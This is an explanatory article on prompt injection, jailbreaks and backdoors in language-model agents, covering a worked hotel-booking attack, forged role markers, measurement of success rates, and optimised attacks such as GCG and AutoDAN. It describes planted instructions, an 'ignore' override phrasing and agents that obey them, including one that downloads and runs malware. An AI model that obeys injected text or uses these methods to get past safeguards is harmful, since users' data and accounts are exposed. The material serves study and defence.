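# Prompt injection against language-model agents and its relation to jailbreaking and backdoor attacks

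## What prompt injection, jailbreaks and backdoors are

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The attacker puts an instruction into material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a screenshot, and the model carries it out as if the user had given it. Two other attacks are closely related. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants during training in a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. It stays hidden until a trigger (a particular word, phrase or image) appears in the input.

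A successful attack on a chatbot that only answers questions produces bad text. An attack on an agent can do more harm, because an agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading the results of its actions and choosing the next one, such as a click, a search or an email. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more opportunities.

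### The agent loop, followed through a hotel search

Suppose someone asks an agent to compare three hotels for a weekend trip. The agent can use a web browser and the user's email account. Its work runs roughly like this:

1. The software joins two pieces of text. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions: what the agent is for, which tools it has, what it must not do. The user request is the question about hotels.
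2. The model reads this text and outputs a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and what to do with it. Here it asks the browser to open the first hotel's page.
3. Ordinary code fetches the page and adds its content to the text. This addition is the tool result.
4. The model reads the whole text again, now longer, and outputs its next action, which is to open the second hotel's page.
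5. The loop goes on until the model outputs a final answer in place of a tool call.

Suppose an attacker has added a paragraph to the second hotel's page, perhaps as a guest review, telling AI assistants that current prices are available only after they forward the user's latest booking confirmation to a certain address. The code in step 3 can't distinguish this paragraph from the others, so it adds the whole page to the text. In step 4 the model may treat the paragraph as page content and continue with the comparison. If the attack works, the model's next tool call goes to the email account, and the code executes it like any other. The agent then returns to the hotels and delivers a sensible comparison, so the user may never notice the attack.

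The payload is the part of the paragraph that the attacker wants carried out, here the instruction to forward the email. The story about prices is packaging, and this sort of packaging works in practice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a successful injection from a simulated workplace, disguised as an access-control notice. It presents the attacker's goal, inviting a new person into the company's chat, as a step the agent must complete before it can do what the user asked. The paper calls this a common technique.

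Prompt injections don't always need packaging. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Computer Use, Anthropic's new demonstration of a computer-use agent, which operates a graphical interface by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Rehberger's web page contained one line asking the computer to download a file and launch it. The agent did, and the file gave him remote control of the machine. The software developer Simon Willison called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work".

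Claude Computer Use received the page as an image, whereas many other agents receive a page's underlying code or extracted text. An agent's observation channel is the form in which it receives its surroundings. In the hotel example, the channel affects how the attacker must write or draw the instruction, but not the logic of the attack.

### Direct and indirect injection

Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" in September 2022. A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, and in the same month Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A vulnerable website builds its database commands by pasting visitors' input into a template, so a visitor who types a fragment of the command language can get the database to execute it. Early LLM applications were built the same way.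 A developer would write an instruction to translate the following text into French, and the software would paste the user's text after it. If that text contained a different instruction, the model would often follow that one instead.

In direct prompt injection, the original form of the attack, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's instructions. In February 2023 a Stanford student used it to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its confidential guidelines and its code name, Sydney, which was awkward for Microsoft but harmed almost no one else.

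Indirect prompt injection is more serious. A third party places the instruction in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. The user, who is the attacker in direct injection, is the victim here. The attacker doesn't need an account with the application or any direct contact with the model, only a way to write something where the model will later read it. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this kind of attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on systems that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Codex models.

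The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, gave several examples of prompt injection in entry *LLM01* of its first list for LLM applications. In one, a web page causes a summarising assistant to delete the user's emails. In another, the assistant's summary includes an image whose web address contains a digest of the private conversation. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the digest to the attacker. In a third, a job applicant's résumé contains an instruction to describe the candidate as excellent.

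Real products have had prompt injection vulnerabilities. In June 2025, Aim Labs disclosed one in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A crafted email could cause the assistant to leak sensitive information without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability the month before and knew of no customers harmed by it.

In writing about agents, "prompt injection" on its own now usually means indirect prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues use the term this way, for attacks in which someone tries to make the system do something its user doesn't intend.

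### Jailbreaks and backdoors

Jailbreaking developed alongside public chatbots. Van hamme writes in *Unmasking Prompt Injection Attacks* that developers worried people would use these systems to write malware, spread misinformation or learn to make dangerous substances. They added safety training, system-level prompts and content filters, but users soon found ways around them. A typical method is to put the request in a different context. One of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues print presents a request for dangerous technical knowledge as background for a spy thriller.

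Jailbreaks and direct injections are easy to confuse because the user types both. A direct injection overrides the developer's instructions, while a jailbreak gets past the model's safety training. For example, a user who gets a translation service to write a limerick has overridden the developer's instructions without breaking any safety rule. If a user gets malware from a model with no system prompt, that is only a jailbreak, because there were no developer's instructions to override. A single message can be both.

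Attackers plant a backdoor much earlier, usually by data poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to a model's training data to change its behaviour. In this case, the model learns to link a trigger with an action. An attacker can also tamper with a finished model before other people download it. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, explains in its guide to OWASP's list that a model with a backdoor can pass routine tests because it can behave normally until the trigger appears.

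In the hotel example, if the model had a backdoor, the attacker could replace the planted paragraph with an innocent-looking phrase that contains no instruction, because the model would already have learned what to do on reading it. A filter that searches web pages for suspicious commands would find none. Chu puts such attacks in a separate class because their payload is in the weights or the training data.

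| | Indirect prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | Jailbreak | Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the malicious input? | A third party | The person typing | The person typing | Someone with influence over training; later, anyone who knows the trigger |
| When does it enter? | During use | During use | During use | During training; the trigger arrives during use |
| What access does the attacker need? | A place to put content that the agent will read | Ordinary use of the application | Ordinary use of the model | A way to alter training data or weights, and a way to get the trigger into an input |
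| Who is harmed? | Mostly the user | Mostly the developer | Mostly the public | Whoever relies on the model |
| Does the payload look harmful on its face? | Often not | Often not | Usually, unless disguised | The trigger need not; the planted behaviour can be anything |

The bottom row matters for defence. A request for a nerve agent recipe is suspicious whoever makes it, but users ask their assistants to forward booking confirmations every day. The request in the hotel case is wrong only because of where it came from, so training a model to recognise dangerous topics will not help. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that jailbreaks usually aim at content that is harmful to the public, while injections harm particular users by leaking their data, changing their files or sending messages in their name.

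An attacker can also combine these techniques. If the text on the hotel page asked for something that the model would refuse even to its own user, the injection would also have to include a jailbreak. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that injections can be used to jailbreak a model and that jailbreaking tactics can help an injection succeed, but it treats the two as distinct techniques.

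### The dispute over classification

Not everyone uses these terms the same way. The disagreement is partly about words, but it has practical effects. A buyer who reads that a product stops "prompt injection" needs to know which column of the table the seller means.

In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking". Willison's definitions, reproduced in the web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, describe prompt injection as an attack on applications that works by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on a model's safety filters. Willison adds that "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection".

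This separation reflects the most important practical fact, which is that a model's resistance to one attack is weak evidence of its resistance to the other. A model could refuse every dangerous question and still forward the booking confirmation, or be jailbroken without ever reading third-party text. But the test doesn't divide the two attacks cleanly. Nearly every public chatbot joins a developer's system prompt to the user's message, so a jailbreak typed into one also involves concatenation. The definition also refers to untrusted *user* input, whereas in the hotel case the user is the one person the agent should trust. That case is distinct because the instruction comes from somebody with no authority over the agent.

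Schulhoff (2024) accepts the distinction in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, after long thinking of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad and of jailbreaking as the special case of breaking a company's terms of service. The version of the post on the teaching site Learn Prompting, *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, traces the change of mind to an exchange on X. Riley Goodside had shown an attack that used invisible text, another user questioned whether it counted as prompt injection, and Willison replied with the distinction.

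OWASP's 2023 entry gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. According to Respan, the August 2026 edition narrows the term to direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols. This is an improvement because an injection with a harmless aim, such as getting the model to write a limerick, no longer counts as a jailbreak.

OWASP writes for people who build applications, and a single entry makes some sense for them because all of these inputs reach the model as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data that a developer could rely on. But the entry is so broad that it is hard to learn much from its rank. Prompt injection came first again in 2026, in a ranking weighted three quarters on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains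 Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any threat with few recorded incidents. The low count also doesn't distinguish a user who gets a chatbot to be rude from a stranger who empties someone's mailbox.

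Many researchers in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies how learning systems behave when someone is trying to make them fail, see little reason to separate the attacks in the first place. The field's classic subject is the adversarial example, an input such as a photograph that an attacker alters so that a classifier mislabels it. Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that the field has studied for a decade. (Schulhoff is among the paper's main contributors, and there's no contradiction in that: the paper keeps the two definitions apart and objects only to the way people test defences.)

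A little notation shows what the attacks have in common. Let *c* be the part of the model's input that the attacker can't change and *x* the part that the attacker may choose from some set *X*. Let *S* be a score for how fully the model's output achieves the attacker's goal. The attacker then looks for

max over *x* in *X* of *S*(model(*c*, *x*)).

In a jailbreak, *x* is the user's message and *S* measures how harmful the answer is. In the hotel case, *c* includes the user's request and the original part of the page, *x* is the planted paragraph, and *S* records whether the email goes out. The search is otherwise the same. A defence's strength depends on its result against the worst *x* anyone can find, and its average result over a list of known attacks is a poor measure of that. A backdoor fits this description less well because its author has also changed the model.

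There is strong evidence for treating jailbreaks and injections as one testing problem. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against injections, and attacked them with a common set of methods: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. But the formula leaves out everything that happens after the model's output. Removing the agent's permission to send email would stop the hotel attack whatever *x* the attacker found, but it would not stop a user from jailbreaking the model to get weapon designs.

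Two other proposals draw the distinction differently. Van hamme holds that jailbreaking is a goal and prompt injection a method, which explains why they overlap so often. A crafted prompt is one way to free a model from its restrictions, and poisoning its training data is another. This account is simple and also covers backdoors, but it counts any malicious prompt as an injection, including one typed into a bare model, which Willison's test rules out.

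Chu prefers to classify attacks by the component they target, arguing that names such as "injection" and "poisoning" group together attacks that need different defences. For example, a perturbation of the model's numerical inputs and a malicious document stored in an agent's long-term memory might both be called "adversarial input", but the first requires a fix in the model and the second a fix in how the agent manages its memory. Classifying attacks this way is probably the most useful approach for someone deciding where to put a safeguard, though it gives less information about who the attacker is or whom the attack hurts.

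### What the attacker can see, and how researchers count success

Reports of attacks usually state what access the attacker had. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues split the black-box case in two. In the less restrictive case, the attacker also sees the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), and so can tell when a failed attempt came close. In the stricter case, the attacker sees only the finished text.

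The person who wrote the hotel paragraph would normally be in the strict black-box position or a worse one, learning only whether an email arrives. But they could open an account with the same product and practise on it first. Researchers therefore tend to assume a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume large computing resources throughout, to find out whether a defence can hold at all. Their results are much less informative about how hard it would be to rob a particular traveller.

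The standard measure of an attack's outcome is the attack success rate, which has two versions that can differ greatly. The rate per attempt is the share of tries that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate per scenario is the share of test situations, each with its own task and payload, in which at least one try succeeds. If ten scenarios get ten tries each and ten tries succeed in total, the rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per scenario is also 10% if all the successes fall in one scenario, but 100% if each scenario has one.

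Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success above the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is about 63%. The formula is only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent: attackers learn from failure, and defenders may notice a pattern. Still, a success rate of 1% per attempt isn't reassuring when an attacker can plant a paragraph on a hundred hotel pages, or on one page that a hundred agents visit.

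The choice of attacks matters as much as the way of counting. Spotlighting is a defence that marks off parts of the input and tells the model which of them to heed. Nasr and colleagues saw success rates as low as 1% against this and a similar defence when they used the ready-made attacks in a standard test of agents. The rate rose above 95% when they used adaptive attacks, which someone designs or optimises against the particular defence under test. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 human participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting. Without the number of tries, that count shows that many different attacks work but not how often they do.

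## Why a model obeys instructions found in its data

In the hotel example, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the hotel's page into one sequence of tokens. It separates them with role markers, which are short labels showing where the system prompt, the user's turn, the model's own output and each tool result begin. The planted paragraph comes after the user's question, behind a marker for tool results. Developers train models to treat text behind that marker as information and text behind the user's marker as a request.

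The markers affect a model's predictions only as far as this training has taught it to respond to them. An operating system can block a program from opening a protected file, whatever the program contains, but a language model has no such check and processes a marker as one more token. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers. The word "forward" gets the same embedding in a guest review as in the user's request, so the model has to work out from context which of the two it is reading.

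*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the markers to a formatting habit; nobody designed them as a security boundary. Early models often responded to a question with another question, so people wrote "User" and "Assistant" in front of the lines to suggest a dialogue. Developers later replaced these labels with formal markers, and added new ones for the model's private reasoning and for tool results as the need arose. The markers gradually came to indicate also how far the model should trust each text.

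### Hand-written injections

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the attack a formal definition. The user's task has an instruction *s*ₜ and some data *x*ₜ. The application joins them and sends them to the model *f*, which returns *f*(*s*ₜ ⊕ *x*ₜ), where ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. The attacker has another task in mind, with its own instruction *s*ₑ and data *x*ₑ, and uses some method *A* to build a compromised version of the user's data:

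*x′* = *A*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₑ, *x*ₑ).

The model now returns *f*(*s*ₜ ⊕ *x′*), and the attack succeeds if the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's. In one example, hiring software uses the model to check whether a résumé shows three years' experience with a programming library. The applicant adds an instruction to print (*s*ₑ) and the word to be printed, "yes" (*x*ₑ).

The words "instead of" are less accurate for agents than for software that gives a single answer, because an agent can do both tasks, as the hotel agent does.

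Each hand-written attack that Liu and colleagues tested is a different choice of *A*. They used each of seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, both as the user's task and as the attacker's. The scores below show how well GPT-4 performed the attacker's task, from 0 to 1.

| Form | What the attacker adds to the data | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain insertion | Only the injected instruction and its data | 0.62 |
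| "Ignore" phrasing | First, a sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions | 0.65 |
| Escape characters | First, a line break or similar character, to suggest that a new section has begun | 0.66 |
| Faked completion | First, a made-up answer to the user's task, to suggest that the task is finished | 0.70 |
| All combined | A line break, a faked answer, another line break and the "ignore" sentence, then the injected task | about 0.75 |

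GPT-4 averaged about 0.76 when given the attacker's tasks directly. The combined attack scored almost as high, but plain insertion also achieved most of that score, so the tricks mattered less than the presence of an instruction in the data.

Larger models tended to be more vulnerable (the correlation between size and score across ten models was 0.63), and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because larger models follow instructions better in general. These models dated from 2023, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist these forms of injection. In a 2026 test by Ye and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a fake user command to upload a secret file. This plain injection succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts against every model except a small open one, where it succeeded in 26%.

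### Forged role markers

Newer models are much less resistant when the attacker imitates the role markers. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) placed an attention-grabbing sentence behind a forged system marker and the payload behind a forged user marker, all inside a tool result. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks in settings such as banking and travel booking, the average attack success rate rose from 5.18% with plain text to 32.05% with forged markers. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 0.3% to 51.4%. Averaged over two benchmarks, the rate rose much less for Grok-2, whose own markers separate roles only weakly.

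An obvious countermeasure is to delete anything that looks like a marker from tool results. To get around this, Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in their forged markers, and the attacks still did better than plain text on all three models they tried. A language model can respond to a slightly altered marker much as it would to a spelling mistake in a question, whereas a parser for a programming language would reject a misspelt keyword.

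The attacker doesn't need to know the target's markers. GPT-4o's markers are secret, but wrapping the payload in gpt-oss's markers raised the success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%. In general, borrowed markers worked better the more closely they resembled the target's own.

### Why agents can't ignore every instruction in their data

Users often want an agent to follow instructions that it finds in its data, so a rule against ever doing so would prevent it from doing what they ask. They ask agents to deal with the requests in this morning's email, fix the fault described in a support ticket, or install a program by following its README, the file that explains how to set it up. In each case, the user has deliberately left the details of the instruction to someone else.

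Agents also have to change their plans because of what they read. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that a missing software component can break a plan made in advance, and that an agent looking for a bug can't know beforehand which files it will need to read or run. In their hardest case, a coding agent reads an instruction in untrusted text to install a package that looks relevant but is malicious. People make this mistake too, since they often follow online troubleshooting advice without checking it. Xiang and colleagues conclude that some cases are so ambiguous that even a perfect model would have to ask its user.

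A strict ban on following instructions found in data can still look good in testing. By one count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or permissions along the way, so a system that can't do this loses little on that benchmark.

A more workable rule would let the agent follow an instruction in its data if doing so serves the user's request. Attackers can exploit that rule too by presenting the payload as a prerequisite of the user's task, as the paragraph on the hotel page does. The agent may be unable to check whether the prerequisite is real.

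A second attack by Chang and colleagues comes closest to testing this technique. They had GPT-4.1 write fake seven-turn conversations that make the attacker's request appear necessary, break it into harmless-looking steps and show the assistant agreeing to it. In one, the user asks what a payment requires, the assistant explains that a compatibility check needs the phone's model, and the user asks the assistant to send the payment with that detail included.

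As plain text, without forged markers, the conversations raised the success rate on AgentDojo from 17.5% to 60.9% against Qwen-3, but only from 1.0% to 1.8% against Llama 4. On the other benchmark, InjecAgent, they did considerably worse against Llama 4 than an ordinary injection did. The conversations also include fake consent from the user, so it is hard to say how much of their effect comes from the claim of necessity.

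### Evidence from inside models

Success rates show that models follow injected instructions, but not why. A model may fail to register where the text came from, or it may register the source and follow the instruction anyway. A defence that makes the source clearer would help with the first problem but might do nothing for the second.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) begins with a test that needs only the model's output. The test inserts an unrelated question, such as what a group of crows is called, into an ordinary task, such as judging whether a sentence about a product launch is positive or negative. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of processing it as text. The separation score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't answer the question when it is part of the data, out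 of those in which it answers when the question is part of the instruction.

Across 9,160 examples, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it answered about four out of five questions it should have left unanswered. None of these questions was an attack or was disguised.

A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test. Further training raised the average for the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they became less useful because they answered only 50.0% of the questions that belonged to the instruction, down from 67.8%. The low initial scores probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers put the data in the user's message and developers train models to answer questions in user messages.

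*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examines attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. In five small open models, when the data contained an injection, some heads shifted weight from the original instruction to the injected one. Stronger attacks caused a larger shift. Hung and colleagues named this the distraction effect and used it to build a detector that raises an alarm when the weight on the original instruction falls too low.

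The detector worked well on short texts, but when Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested it on 51 agent cases from AgentDojo in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, it did little better than guessing for most model families. They attribute this to the long, structured tool results that agents read. This is plausible, because a long hotel page can draw attention away from the user's question without containing any attack. The sample is small, but it is a more realistic test than the original one.

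Ye and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether models register where text comes from. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which role the model assigns to each token. So that the probes would learn only the effect of the role markers, they wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles. They then placed text written by real users behind a tool marker. In four open models, the probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user and at most 20% that it came from a tool, which indicates that the text's style influenced the assigned role more than its marker did.

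How strongly the model represented an injected command as the user's also predicted whether the attack would work. Ye and colleagues put the same file-stealing command into 212 wrappers, some of which stated that the next text came from the user. They ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by this measure. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

The researchers also added a fake chain of thought to a web page, imitating the style of the target model's private reasoning. This raised the success rate of the secret-file attack to between 56% and 70%. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications (such as that the request is fine because the user is wearing a green shirt) worked about as well as plausible ones, at 60% against 63%. Rewording the forgeries to remove the model's style but keep the argument reduced the success rate from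 61% to 10%.

This evidence makes it likely, though not certain, that these models often fail to register the source in the first place. The probes can detect only information that a model stores in a fairly simple form, so they could miss a correct record of the source. The probed models were also of moderate size, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (learned numbers), and larger ones may differ.

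### The SQL comparison and the case for a new architecture

SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name, has a reliable fix called the parameterised query. The developer sends the database a command with blanks in it and sends the visitor's input separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the blanks, so if a visitor types database code into a name field, the database searches for that text as a name.

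In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection leads security professionals to expect a similar fix. A database is designed to treat commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Training models to prefer one kind of text, or marking data with delimiters, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

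The post proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The hotel agent fits this description because it can read the user's mailbox and the author of the fake review can't. On this view, developers should assume that someone will eventually trick the agent, and limit what it can do when that happens.

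Other researchers accept the diagnosis but think the missing distinction could be built into the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this some months before the post. The method changes the embedding of every token that arrives as data by splitting its list of numbers into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The word "forward" then has a different representation in a hotel page than in a user's request, from the first layer onwards. The surrounding software selects which tokens to rotate according to where they came from, so the payload is still rotated even if an attacker imitates the user's style or forges a marker.

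Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned several open models in this way on ordinary instruction data, with no examples of attacks. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for the same models using markers and an explanatory prompt. The share of successful attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injections, but only from 45% to 36% on a harder one.

Despite these gains, the method does not separate instructions from data as strictly as a parameterised query does. The rotation gives the model a label that attackers can't forge, but the model has to learn from examples how to treat rotated text, and nothing guarantees that it will apply what it has learned. The developer must also decide in advance which inputs are data. That is reasonable for a program that only summarises emails, but much less so for a general-purpose agent whose user has asked it to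 follow the steps in a README. Zverev and colleagues treat assistants that must distinguish instructions from data during a task as outside the scope of their work.

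## Optimised attack text, from GCG and AutoDAN to attacks on agents

Most of the injections described so far were written by hand. A program can also search for attack text by trying many candidates and keeping the ones that work best. Researchers built the first reliable programs of this kind in 2023 to jailbreak chatbots, and others soon adapted them to injection.

### How GCG builds a suffix

The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a request that the model would refuse, without changing the request itself. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

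A search needs a score that improves gradually, and the harmfulness of an answer is hard to measure that way. GCG uses a simpler score: how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so an answer that begins this way usually continues with what the user asked for. GCG includes the restatement because a search aimed only at "Sure" might find a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

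If *x* is the whole input and *t*₁, …, *t*ₕ are the tokens of the target opening, the loss is

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₕ | *x*).

It falls as the opening becomes more likely and would reach zero if the opening were certain. GCG lowers it by repeating four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position in the suffix. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token stood there instead.
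2. For each of the 20 positions, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these swaps at random, runs the model on each altered suffix and records the actual loss.
4. It keeps the altered suffix with the lowest loss and starts again.

Step 3 is necessary because a gradient is accurate only for very small changes, and replacing one word with another is not a small change. Suppose a three-word suffix reads "lamp river seven" and the target opening has a probability of 0.02%, which is a loss of about 8.5. With invented numbers, one round might look like this:

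| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Actual loss after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "river" to "orange" | −1.9 | 8.9 |
| "river" to "table" | −1.4 | 7.1 |
| "seven" to "north" | −1.1 | 8.0 |

The swap with the best estimate actually increases the loss, so GCG takes the second one. The suffix becomes "lamp table seven", and the probability of the target opening rises to about 0.08%. This is still tiny, but the gains multiply over hundreds of such swaps.

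Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps, so a full run tests 256,000 candidates. The open models they attacked have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. By using the gradient to choose swaps, GCG tests fewer candidates in a full run than it would by trying every swap once. An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost identical but picks one position in advance at each step and tests swaps only there. When the task was to make Vicuna-7B print an exact harmful sentence, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the sentences and GCG for 88%.

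GCG can also optimise one suffix for many requests. It sums the losses over 25 requests, adding a new request only when the suffix works on the earlier ones, and can also sum losses over several models. A suffix optimised on four open models got GPT-3.5 to comply with 47.4% of 388 new requests, and Claude 2 with 1.8%. At least one of several suffixes worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

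These rates are out of date because they describe models from 2023. The finding that still matters is that text optimised on a model with public weights can work on one with secret weights. In one run, though, transfer to other models improved during the first half of the optimisation and then declined, probably because the suffix had begun to overfit the models it was optimised on.

### Perplexity and the two AutoDANs

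Gibberish is easy to detect. The usual test is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 12 means the model predicts each token about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 12 candidates. GCG does nothing to keep perplexity low, because its loss depends only on the target opening.

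Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *AutoDAN* that ordinary user prompts had a median perplexity of 126, while GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7B averaged 287,884. That average is about nine times the perplexity any text would have under a model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 884 reduced the suffixes' success rate on new requests from 96.4% to zero. It also flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, which is a lot for a filter that blocks messages but might be acceptable for one that sends them for review.

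The attacker can respond by adding a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss, but this helped only a little. Perplexity fell to 1,143, and 21.1% of attacks succeeded with the filter in place. GCG edits a fixed-length string in random places, and changing an early word can make everything after it incoherent.

Two groups solved this problem in different ways in the same month, and both named their methods AutoDAN. The name comes from "Do Anything Now", a family of handwritten jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a character without restrictions.

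*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and recombination. It starts with one handwritten jailbreak and has a language model rewrite it in many ways. It scores each version with GCG's loss and passes the best ones unchanged to the next generation. It picks parents from the rest, favouring better versions, then exchanges sentences between them and has the language model reword some of the offspring. It also gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and uses high-scoring words to replace their near-synonyms elsewhere. The search stops when the target model's answer no longer contains a typical refusal phrase.

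The genetic AutoDAN needs less access to the model than GCG because its score requires the probability of the target opening but no gradients. Against Llama 2, the handwritten starting prompt succeeded on 2.3% of requests, GCG on 45.4% and the genetic AutoDAN on 60.8%. With a perplexity filter, GCG's success rate fell to zero, while AutoDAN's stayed at 60.8%. AutoDAN's prompts also transferred better between models, with those written for Vicuna working on Guanaco, another open model, in 70.6% of cases, against 11.9% for GCG. Generating one prompt took about 12 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, compared with 15 for GCG. The method did poorly when Llama 2 had a robust system prompt.

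Zhu and colleagues still used gradients but generated the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, as a language model does. Their method chooses each token by adding a score for how much it helps towards the target opening to a score for how naturally it follows the text so far. The balance between the scores shifts automatically with the context. The choice depends mainly on the attack score when many continuations are natural, as after "by", and on readability when there are few, as after "by inject", where "ing" is almost the only natural continuation.

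The resulting suffixes had a perplexity of 12, well below that of ordinary prompts, and 88.0% of attacks succeeded with or without the filter. The filter could have brought that below 60% only by flagging more than 90% of ordinary prompts. Although the search started from nothing, it often arrived at tricks that people use, such as setting the request in a fictional city or asking for the answer as code. This may help explain why readable prompts transfer well, since they seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share.

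Perplexity is even less useful for screening what an agent reads. Suppose a hotel page has 980 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds a 20-token GCG string with a perplexity of 287,884. The perplexity of the whole page rises only to about 24. A filter can avoid this by scoring short windows of text separately, but it may then flag harmless booking codes, addresses and price tables, which are also hard to predict. Neither method catches a planted paragraph written in plain English.

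### When the target is a tool call

To use these methods for injection, the attacker must change the target. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) replaced "Sure, here is" with the start of a tool call naming the attacker's tool. For an agent that writes out its reasoning before acting, they used a sentence saying it would use that tool. In the hotel example, the target would be the start of a call to the email account.

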